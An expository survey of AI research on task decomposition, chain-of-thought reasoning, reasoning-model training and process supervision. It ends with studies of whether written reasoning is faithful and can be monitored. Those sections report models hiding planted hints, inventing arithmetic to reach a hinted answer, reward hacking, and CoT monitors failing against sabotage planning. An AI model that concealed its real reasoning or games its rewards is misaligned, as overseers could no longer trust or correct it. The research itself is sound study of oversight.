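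In return, decomposition made supervision far cheaper. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, and the researchers estimated that direct supervision would cost over 50 times more per data point. The labelers produced about 100,000 summaries and comparisons. In the same time, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books. This estimate assumes that each reading produces one summary. A labeler who has finished a book could also rank a dozen model summaries of it, which would lower the ratio, but Wu and colleagues still expected the undivided task to be much harder for a model to learn.

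### What people who had read the books thought

For the final evaluation, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labelers read each book and wrote their own summaries, then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human summary, and over 15% scored 5. The model's average was still well below the human one. The two labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, so the gap is unlikely to come from inconsistent ratings.

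The choice of new books matters because GPT-3 already knew many older ones. When the researchers changed the names of many characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort, which no longer appeared in the text. Without seeing any text or summary, GPT-3 also achieved state-of-the-art results on a standard set of questions about books and films on every measure but one, where it came very close. Wu and colleagues reported good scores on that set for answers based on their summaries, but the 40 new books are much better evidence that the tree itself works.

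Some models trained only on the first subtree of each book, which is one second-level summary and the 10 to 13 chunks beneath it, or roughly the first 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. They summarized whole books about as well as models trained on tasks from across the tree. This result is harder to interpret, but it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise long tasks through short ones, because the models applied what they learned from openings to material several levels higher in the tree.

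It also means that all the measurable improvement came from one level of assisted supervision. The model's summaries allowed people to give feedback near the top of the tree, but that feedback brought no improvement, and the largest model got noticeably worse in its last round of full-tree training. Wu and colleagues offered as possible explanations that they had done little tuning on the largest model, because it was expensive to run, and that labelers agreed with each other less when their input was incoherent, which was more common higher in the tree. Also, only about a third of the reinforcement-learning tasks were chunk summaries, although chunks make up most of the tree. None of this fully explained the drop, and the researchers could not rule out a bug. So the study does not show that each level of supervision can keep making the next one possible.

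### What gets lost on the way up

Readers gave whole-book summaries lower ratings than labelers gave to summaries at any single level, because the final summary contains the mistakes of every level below it. Readers most often complained that the model confused characters. The novel *In an Instant* is about Finn, who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. One of the model's summaries, which scored 2, says that the crash kills another character, Mo, but a few sentences later Mo is at a wedding, noticing that her mother is standing alone. Each sentence is plausible by itself. The model had apparently given Finn's part to Mo somewhere in the tree, and no call's input included enough of the story to reveal the mistake.

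Another error began at the lowest level of summaries. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance with her. The call that summarized the passage didn't have the rest of the chapter, so it wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". The calls above it received the mistaken summary without the text needed to correct it, so better judgment at those levels would not have helped.

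The final summary can omit one of a book's main themes even if no chunk's summary contains a mistake. For example, a novel may show love or resentment building through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in the summary of its chunk. Mysteries have a related problem, because a clue on page 20 may look trivial until page 300. Labelers complained that summaries often missed the essence of a story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president.

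A small experiment suggests that some of this information is lost because the prompts for the lower calls don't indicate which details will matter. Wu and colleagues ran the same model over the whole tree again, but added a question about the book to every call and asked for an answer or any relevant information. By their own count, 29 out of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the resulting top-level text, compared with 10 from an ordinary summary.

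The way a task is split can thus determine whether the pieces are useful. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, give the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. The right answer may never reach the final step if each call reports only the second-smallest number in its own chunk, but it always will if each call reports its two smallest. In their system, a planning model works this out and writes the instructions for the other calls, whereas the program that divided OpenAI's books applied the same rule to all of them. Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to split the task might solve some of their problems, but doubted that it would help capture a theme spread thinly through a book. A planner can tell every call to look for signs of resentment only if it already has some indication that resentment is important.

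### What the study says about the dispute

The study supports the decomposability claim, at least for the models of 2021. A novel was too long for a single call to GPT-3, but many calls together produced summaries that people who had read the novel sometimes rated as highly as a typical human summary. The study also supports the claim that people can train a model on a natural-language task without reading the full input, which the 2018 experiment could not test. However, Ought had found that its results depended heavily on the choice of task, and summarization may be unusually easy to decompose because every subtask is another summary.

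The book-summarization experiment gives much less support to the distributed-understanding claim. Each call to GPT-3 lacked information but had every concept it needed, such as what a marriage proposal or a dance is. A labeler could have read any of the books in a couple of days, and 80 readings were enough for the final evaluation. Summarizing a popular novel doesn't meet Yudkowsky's challenge, which concerned work that no member of the group could understand even with unlimited time to read. The lost themes do resemble his picture of a group in which nobody sees the whole, though. They show that a group's output can miss a pattern even when every member has done its own job properly.

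The study also left out much of iterated amplification. A fixed program split the books, whereas in Christiano's scheme the human overseer does the splitting, and it is a large part of what the model is supposed to learn. The researchers did not distil the tree into one model that summarizes a book directly. This would have required a model that could take in a whole book, and they expected it to save little computation, since most of the computation in the tree goes into reading the chunks. Labelers judged only the quality of summaries, so the results don't test the preservation claim.

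### Reading the book in one pass

By 2025, some models had context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, about 500 times GPT-3's and enough for a whole book. Summarizing a book therefore no longer requires a tree of summaries, and researchers can ask whether that method is still a good one.

Later studies usually test a simpler version than OpenAI's. *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) calls this version hierarchical merging. It keeps the tree but prompts an existing model, with no special training. The closest comparison on books is *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025), which tested Llama 3.1 on 194 literary works published after 2022. The works averaged about 133,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, has a window of 128,000. The single-pass version cut off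 whatever did not fit, so the model did not always see the whole book.

They also tried giving the merging steps some of the original text, much as Wu and colleagues had wanted to do for their labelers. In one variant, key sentences from the book accompanied the lower summaries. In another, they replaced them. The results for the larger of two Llama models were:

| Method | Facts shared with an expert's summary (score out of 100) | Automatic check against the book (score out of 100) | Correct claims, one book checked by hand |
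|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 35.2 | 57.9 | 60.0% |
| Tree of summaries | 42.2 | 57.8 | 59.1% |
| Tree with key sentences added | 45.6 | 58.5 | 72.7% |
| Tree with key sentences instead of summaries | 23.5 | 59.7 | 48.8% |

The plain tree covered more of what an expert considered important, but it was no more accurate. In the book that Ou and Lapata checked by hand, 27.3% of the plain tree's claims contradicted the text, compared with 20% for the single pass. One book is very little evidence. Still, in both the hand check and the comparison with experts, the tree did best when the merging steps could see parts of the book as well as the summaries. The version that did worst on both of those measures scored highest on the automatic check against the book, so the automatic check is a poor guide here.

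Trees did worse on large collections of news. In *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization*, Pratapa and Mitamura (2025) used models that could take in 128,000 tokens to summarize sets of roughly 100 documents, both real news and synthetic texts. One of the researchers compared four methods on 62 of the synthetic sets without knowing which method produced each summary. The tree's summary was among the worst in 44 cases and among the best in 13, compared with 10 and 28 for a single pass over all the documents. A method that first searched for relevant documents did best.

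Pratapa and Mitamura also measured how much important information the summaries contained at each stage. The best intermediate summaries contained more of it than either the tree's final summary or the single-pass summary, so the merging steps had dropped important material that the lower calls had included. Summaries became more abstract towards the top of the tree, where they often lost names and numbers.

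Xu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They separate a divided system's losses into three factors:

share of the ideal score kept = task × merging × chunks

The first factor is the share that a perfect merger could achieve from perfect notes on each chunk. The second is what remains when a real model does the merging, and the third is what remains when the notes contain errors. A single pass avoids all three losses, but models get worse as their input gets longer. If quality falls more than proportionally with length, while each chunk adds at most a fixed loss, dividing the text must give better results beyond some length. In tests with 128,000 tokens and models such as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, dividing the text helped with summaries, although the researchers scored these by word overlap with a reference summary, a crude measure. Dividing did badly at identifying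 characters from dialogue, where the clues are spread across chunks. OpenAI's labelers complained most about much the same weakness.

On this account, the length at which a tree of summaries starts to work better should rise as models get better at using long inputs. Models are not yet very good at this. According to *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026), none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of a novel beyond 64,000 tokens, less than half the length of an average novel. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize 25 classics, once with the full text and once from memory. For most books, the full text gave a more complete summary. But the summaries from memory were rated more complete for *Ulysses*, and for *The Count of Monte Cristo* with some pairings of summarizing model and judge. The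 judges were the same two models, and their instructions asked about completeness rather than accuracy, so a summary from memory could have been rated higher because of invented details. The result still suggests that a model can make poor use of a text of half a million words.

Single-pass summaries also emphasize some parts of a book over others. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and matched each sentence to the chapters it described. The models gave more space to the endings than Wikipedia's writers did, whereas OpenAI's tree had emphasized the early parts of a book. Neither Hicke and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues ran a tree on the same books, so their results show weaknesses in single-pass reading, but not that a tree would do better.

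For capability, decomposition was once a necessity and is now one option among several. The tree still helped a model near the limit of its context window, but it helped more when the merging steps had access to the original text, which is evidence against the idea that each subtask needs only a little context. Retrieving passages from the source can also replace summarizing altogether. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) describes a system that searches an article section by section and passes on only the passages relevant to a question. It answered 81% of 179 questions about 20 articles correctly using about a quarter of the text, with no detectable difference from a model that received the whole article. The articles were only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens long, so this result is only a promising sign for books.

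The argument from supervision has held up better, because longer context windows don't help the labeler. A person still needs about 12 hours to read a novel, whether the summary came from 200 calls or from one. With a tree of summaries, a labeler can also trace an isolated fact down through the levels to the page it came from, which a single pass does not allow. But many errors are not isolated facts. In *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of novels, a checker has to compare passages from different chapters, and looking up one passage at a time is not enough. For example, a labeler can't check the claim that a wife slowly comes to resent her husband by reading a single page.

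## Chain-of-thought prompting and models trained to reason at length

OpenAI's book summarizer split its work across about 200 calls, each with its own piece of text. A language model can also break up a problem within a single call by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In 2022, researchers found that this could triple a model's score on school maths problems without further training. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought.

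### Why writing things down helps

A Transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can happen one after another. This is a problem when each step of a question needs the result of the step before, but not when the parts are independent.

Suppose a model has to work out where each of five cups in a row is after a thousand swaps. If it must answer immediately, it has to fit all the updates into its layers, and if it has too few layers, it needs a shortcut. If it writes down the arrangement after each swap, the next pass starts from the bottom layer with the latest arrangement in its input, which lengthens the sequence of operations the model can perform. Later passes can also use the internal results of earlier ones, but this doesn't lengthen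 the sequence, because each layer can only draw on results from the layer beneath it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved this formally in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, for Transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. In one pass, such a network can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Following five cups through an ever longer list of swaps is outside this class. If the network may write T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, provided that the network's internal representations grow slightly with the length of the input.

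They also trained small Transformers on four tasks. Adding numbers and keeping the remainder is easy to do in parallel. The other three tasks, combining permutations, repeatedly squaring a number, and evaluating a logical circuit, probably require work in sequence. On these three, models with a chain-of-thought needed only a few layers, while models without one needed many layers or failed altogether.

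How much a chain adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain adds very little if its number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the number of steps is proportional to the length itself, the chain is long enough to follow the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, and they don't show that training will find that setting.

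### The first results

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did not train anything. They put eight solved problems in front of each new question and wrote out the reasoning for each solution, so that the model would continue in the same style. Their main benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. Two other sets, SingleOp and MultiArith, contain one-step and multi-step arithmetic problems. PaLM is a Google model, and the percentages are correct answers:

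| Model | Benchmark | Answer only | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | GSM8K | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | GSM8K | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | SingleOp | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | MultiArith | 42.2% | 94.7% |

The largest PaLM could already solve nearly all the one-step problems. Writing out the steps raised its score on multi-step problems to about the same level, as one would expect if it had the individual skills but could not combine them all at once. The smallest PaLM did not benefit from the technique. Small models wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and often scored lower than when they answered directly. This fits Cotra's assumption of an ability threshold, though the threshold here is for school arithmetic rather than general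 intelligence.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra computation alone explained the gain. With LaMDA, another Google model, accuracy on GSM8K was 6.5% for direct answers and 14.3% with a chain-of-thought. LaMDA scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, and 6.1% when it gave its answer before the reasoning. The dots give the model additional passes, but they are the same whatever the earlier passes worked out, so they carry no result forward. This agrees with the theory, although nobody had trained LaMDA to make use of dots.

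The worked examples were not essential. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima 2022) reports that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The model split the problems itself after a general instruction, whereas in Christiano's salt and sugar example a person had to work out how to split the question. The model could do this because it had learned how people lay out solutions from a great deal of human writing.

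Errors accumulate as chains get longer. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name. Given examples with two-word names, the largest PaLM got 94.8% right on three-word names but only 63.0% on four-word names. If errors are independent and never corrected, a model that gets 99% of its steps right will complete only about 37% of hundred-step chains without a mistake. *LongCoT*, a recent benchmark of 2,500 problems in subjects from chemistry to chess, isolates this difficulty. Each step is manageable for a leading model, but a full solution can take hundreds of thousands of tokens.

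### Training models on reasoning that worked

Prompting draws on whatever ability the model already has. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, showed that a model could improve by learning from its own chains-of-thought. Their method needs about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers, and it repeats the following loop:

1. The model writes a chain-of-thought and an answer for every question.
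2. A program discards every chain that led to a wrong answer.
3. For the questions it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The program keeps these chains too if they end in the right answer, but removes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything that remains, then start again with the improved model.

One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the hint that the answer is a grocery cart, the model could reason backwards that the answer must be a place where people keep groceries before paying. Without these hints, the training loop stops improving the model, since it learns nothing from problems it never solves.

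Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters. At first, it got less than 1% of two-digit additions right, even with worked examples. After 16 rounds, it solved 89.5% of additions of up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

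In mathematical terms, the method approximately maximizes the expected number of correct answers, J:

J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the right answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning that leads to ŷᵢ isn't scored. This makes STaR a simple form of reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

Developers later applied reinforcement learning to chains of thought on a far larger scale, producing what are known as reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the first prominent one, o1, which ranked in the 89th percentile in competitive programming. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American school maths contest, would have placed it among the top 500 students in the country. OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek later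 published many more about its own model, R1.

DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned without human examples of reasoning. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a program checks the final answers and the format. Training then makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same credit, even tokens in mistaken steps of a solution that reached the right answer. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%, or 86.7% when its most common answer over many attempts was counted. R1-Zero already wrote out its reasoning when it scored 15.6%, so the improvement measures how much better it learned to use a chain of thought, not how much using one helps compared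 with answering directly.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek added some conventional training and a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that later versions extended to cover R1, describes two further stages. In the first, the model wrote many candidate solutions, and DeepSeek kept the best, as in STaR, and fine-tuned on these and material on other subjects, about 800,000 samples in total. In the second, learned models of human preferences scored R1 for helpfulness and safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the finished R1 got 79.8% on the AIME, while the corresponding version of o1 got 79.2%.

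### How long a task models can complete

Contest problems are short, so they don't show how long a task a model can complete. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures this by a model's time horizon. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives METR's figures as nearly two hours for o3, a successor to o1, and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026.

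Horizons depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the length of tasks from models' performance instead of timing people on each one, and covers several benchmarks as well as METR's tasks. It puts the leading models' horizon at about two hours. The horizon falls to about 40 minutes if the models have to succeed 80% of the time, because they can often finish longer tasks but not reliably.

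Woodruff and colleagues asked in 2026 how long a task frontier models can complete without chain-of-thought. The difference between such a horizon and METR's would not measure the contribution of written reasoning, because the tasks also differ. METR's software tasks require a model to write code, run it and respond to the errors. Later passes can read that code, so no model could do these tasks without intermediate text. A test that rules out intermediate text has to use questions with very short answers, and an hour spent on such a question is not comparable to an hour of programming. Running code also reveals errors, which helps the model whether or not it reasons well.

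A fairer test gives one model the same questions with and without a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues did this, but their models and problems date from 2022. Repeating the test with today's reasoning models would still be imperfect, because developers train these models to depend on long chains, and they may do worse without one than if they had been trained differently.

### Is this amplification?

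Chain-of-thought reasoning is capability amplification on Christiano's broad definition, because many passes through the model together solve problems that one pass can't. In his simplest arrangement, one copy of the model writes a hint for another. A chain of thought extends this to thousands of copies, each of which adds one token to the hint.

In the training loop, a model works slowly, a program selects its successes, and training on them produces a better model for the next round. Zelikman and colleagues compare STaR to expert iteration, in which a fast apprentice learns to imitate a slower expert and then takes the expert's place. AlphaGo Zero works on much the same principle.

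In iterated amplification, though, the distilled model is supposed to answer without the slow process. STaR trains a model to write better chains of thought, but the model still has to write them. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained to copy R1's reasoning also have to write it out, even though developers call this distillation too. (These models did better than small models trained directly by reinforcement learning.) For some tasks, no model can learn to answer in one pass, because a general solution needs more sequential steps than the network has layers. The 2018 experiment did not reach this limit because its problems had a fixed maximum size. Developers could avoid the limit by letting the distilled model write intermediate steps too, but it would then be slower and more expensive to run than the fast model in the original plan.

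The comparison with factored cognition is weaker because each pass in a chain of thought can draw on the entire question, everything written so far, and internal results of earlier passes that never appear in the text. Ought's relay players and the members of Yudkowsky's imagined group, by contrast, were cut off from the rest of the work. Chain-of-thought therefore gives no evidence that isolated workers can do hard thinking, and its success may owe a lot to the lack of isolation. Splitting a question into parts that are answered in separate contexts is a much closer test of factored cognition.

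The safety argument for amplification doesn't carry over either. Christiano's induction starts from an aligned model, but a single forward pass only chooses the next token, and it is hard to say what it would mean for that choice to be well-intentioned. The induction also relies on narrow training, whereas a reward for correct answers encourages any method that produces them, whether or not a person would have thought of it or approved of it. Amplification was supposed to work without that freedom, which is a large part of why reasoning models improved so much.

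Reasoning models could take this route because a program can check answers in maths and programming. Success on the AIME doesn't make it easier to score economic policy or the other tasks that amplification was meant for. To make R1 helpful and safe, DeepSeek had to go back to learned models of human preferences.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Process supervision, a form of training in which a person judges each step, is closer to what Christiano had in mind. Outcome supervision judges only the final answer. The difference matters because a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. In one of Wei and colleagues' problems, a third of 36 sunbathing penguins go for a swim, another third go into a cave, and the model must work out how many remain. LaMDA calculated that 12 penguins were swimming and 12 were in the cave, then gave the correct answer, 12, without doing the subtraction.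 Outcome supervision would reward this solution in full.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two at OpenAI. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to contest-level maths problems, and people marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous up to the first mistake. They produced 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these labels. It scores a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is right:

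score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps with a probability of 95% each give a score of about 0.60. Ought's film-review experiment combined verdicts in a similar way, but each judge saw only one step. OpenAI gave both its labelers and its reward model the solution from the beginning.

The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The chosen answers were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to choose from, accuracy was 72.9% with process supervision, 63.8% with outcome supervision and 61.3% with a simple majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, which the large reward model labeled in place of humans, and process supervision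 still did better.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision also has advantages for alignment, because it rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse. But their experiment tested only how well reward models choose between finished solutions. They deliberately did not train the generator with reinforcement learning, so they did not find out what happens when a model has a strong incentive to write steps that merely look right. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that process and outcome supervision gave similar accuracy on easier problems, though fewer of the correct answers had faulty reasoning under process supervision.

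DeepSeek tried process supervision early in its work on R1 and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the reasons. Outside tidy maths problems, it is hard to define a single step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model may also find ways to score well with a learned judge without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking, and the judge then needs retraining. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used fixed rules instead of learned reward models, even for final answers.

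Researchers still work on process supervision, but they increasingly get their labels from sources other than people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several ways to do this. One, called Math-Shepherd, has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If six out of eight continuations succeed, the step might get a score of 0.75. These scores help the model locate where a solution went wrong, but they are still outcome supervision applied to each step, since nobody has judged whether the step is sound. *LeanPRM* itself gets labels using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a judge that reads ordinary mathematical prose. These labels reflect whether a step is valid, but they are only available for arguments that someone can translate into formal mathematics.

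*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that any learned judge of steps is opaque and open to gaming, problems developers had only just escaped by checking final answers with a program. When a model acts in the world instead of doing maths, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers end up estimating its value from the eventual outcome. This is the important case for an overseer in Christiano's sense, because if people can't judge the individual steps of a difficult task, process supervision needs the same kind of help from capable assistants that amplification was meant to provide.

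### What follows for the three claims

Chain-of-thought is strong evidence for a loose form of the decomposability claim, in which a "node" is one pass through a network and all the nodes share their context. Large models can use many passes to solve problems they fail to solve in one, and the gain is greatest on problems with several steps. The results provide very little evidence for or against the stricter form, in which each node works on its own piece.

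Chain-of-thought results don't bear on the distributed-understanding claim, because every pass uses the same network and has access to all the concepts it learned. The theorems don't support the claim either. They show that many simple steps can carry out any computation of a certain length, but Merrill and Sabharwal prove their result by having the Transformer simulate a Turing machine, one written step at a time. Yudkowsky had already ruled out this kind of case with his example of an immortal dog. Any understanding belongs to the program that the machine runs, and somebody still has to come up with that program.

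None of these experiments tested the preservation claim, because none measured whether a model's values stayed the same as its reasoning improved. A readable chain-of-thought would at least let people look for signs of trouble, if the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

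## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

People who oversee a model by reading its chain-of-thought assume that the written steps produced its answer. Christiano's salt and sugar example doesn't need this assumption, because the person asked for two figures, compared them and reported the result. A language model that writes out its steps may have reached its answer before writing the first one. An overseer could then check every step, find nothing wrong, and still not know what produced the answer.

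Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into three conditions: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must disclose the important influences on the answer. A chain-of-thought can meet one condition and fail another, and the two best-known early tests measured different conditions.

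### Two tests from 2023

Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted a bias in the prompt and checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for the new question too, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When B was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

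The prompts differ only in the planted feature, which changes the answer without appearing in the reasoning. As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, the question therefore can't affect the answer solely through what the model writes about it.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning steps. The researchers used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains-of-thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut each chain off after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three probably made no difference.

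In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. One question described a population in which 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The first model had originally multiplied the two figures and correctly chosen 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6% and chose the option 4.67%, so it was evidently using the text.

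The scores below are roughly averages over all the places where the researchers cut or altered a chain of reasoning. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and 1 means it always did.

| Questions | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | Effect of a planted mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
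| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model could answer nearly all the school science questions without reasoning, and its written reasoning made almost no difference to its answers. On algebra, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

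A smaller, 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large one did on seven of the eight sets. In separate tests on addition, models relied less on their reasoning when the sums were easier. By this measure, faithfulness depends on how hard a task is for a particular model, and more tasks are easy for a more capable model.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning could help for reasons other than its apparent meaning. Rows of dots in place of the reasoning gave no benefit, as in Wei and colleagues' test with LaMDA. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the choice of words.

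In these tests, a model that notices a planted mistake and openly corrects it is counted as ignoring the reasoning, because its answer doesn't change. A chain can also pass these tests and fail Turpin's. If a row of Bs leads a model to write an argument for B, the answer may depend on every sentence of that argument even though the argument doesn't mention the Bs. The researchers could not independently observe the model's internal process, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but could not prove that any chain was faithful.

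### How often reasoning models mention a hint

In 2025 researchers repeated the planted-hint test on reasoning models. They added an answer to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and looked at cases in which the model adopted it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In one of their examples, the hint on a trigonometry problem was that the answer is 4, and the model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4.

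This was still an improvement on the models of 2023. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the researchers tested only one kind of hint, which exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user.

Gaps also appear when nobody has planted anything. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without noting the change. The final answer is right, but following the written steps would have given a different one.

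*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that researchers read too much into written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint, because calling every omission unfaithful assumes that a network's computation could be written out as a neat sequence of steps. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but an overseer still has to care about what the model left out. The reasoning can harmlessly omit how the model recalled a formula, but it matters a great deal if it omits that the model copied the answer from a leaked answer key.

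### The argument from hard tasks

A model can take in a hint such as "the answer is C" in a single pass, without needing to write anything about it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organizations, argues that harder reasoning is different. It distinguishes between models that write their reasoning down because they have to and models that merely tend to.

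A Transformer can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something down. If serious misbehaviour takes more steps than that, as planning sabotage while avoiding detection probably would, some of the reasoning has to be in the text. People can usually understand that text, because models learn from human writing to use words in their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues concede, however, that the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all.

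METR tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models maths questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, this time with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, not multiple-choice options, so guessing was impractical. The 131 clues ranged from obvious to laborious to work out. One was a fake software log that set the answer to the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning nor mentioned the clue.

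This is far better than 25%, but METR had also relaxed the definition of faithfulness. A model could claim that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, carry out the rest of the calculation in the clue, and still count as faithful. The steps are there, even though the model's story about where they came from is false. When METR required the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently, and it acknowledged that the prompt could have made them mention the clues unusually often.

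METR argues for the looser standard because an overseer mainly needs to detect the behaviour. It gave another model the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. If only one run in a thousand used a clue, the same rates would produce about 38 false alarms for each real case. That could be acceptable if a person or a better model can check the flagged runs easily.

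*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a task without needing to mention the particular influence an overseer cares about. In one experiment, open models chose between ten thyroid diagnoses. The researchers used only cases where the model, if made to answer immediately, gave the right diagnosis a probability below 1%, so it could not have settled on the answer in advance. They compared its answers with and without one fact about the patient.

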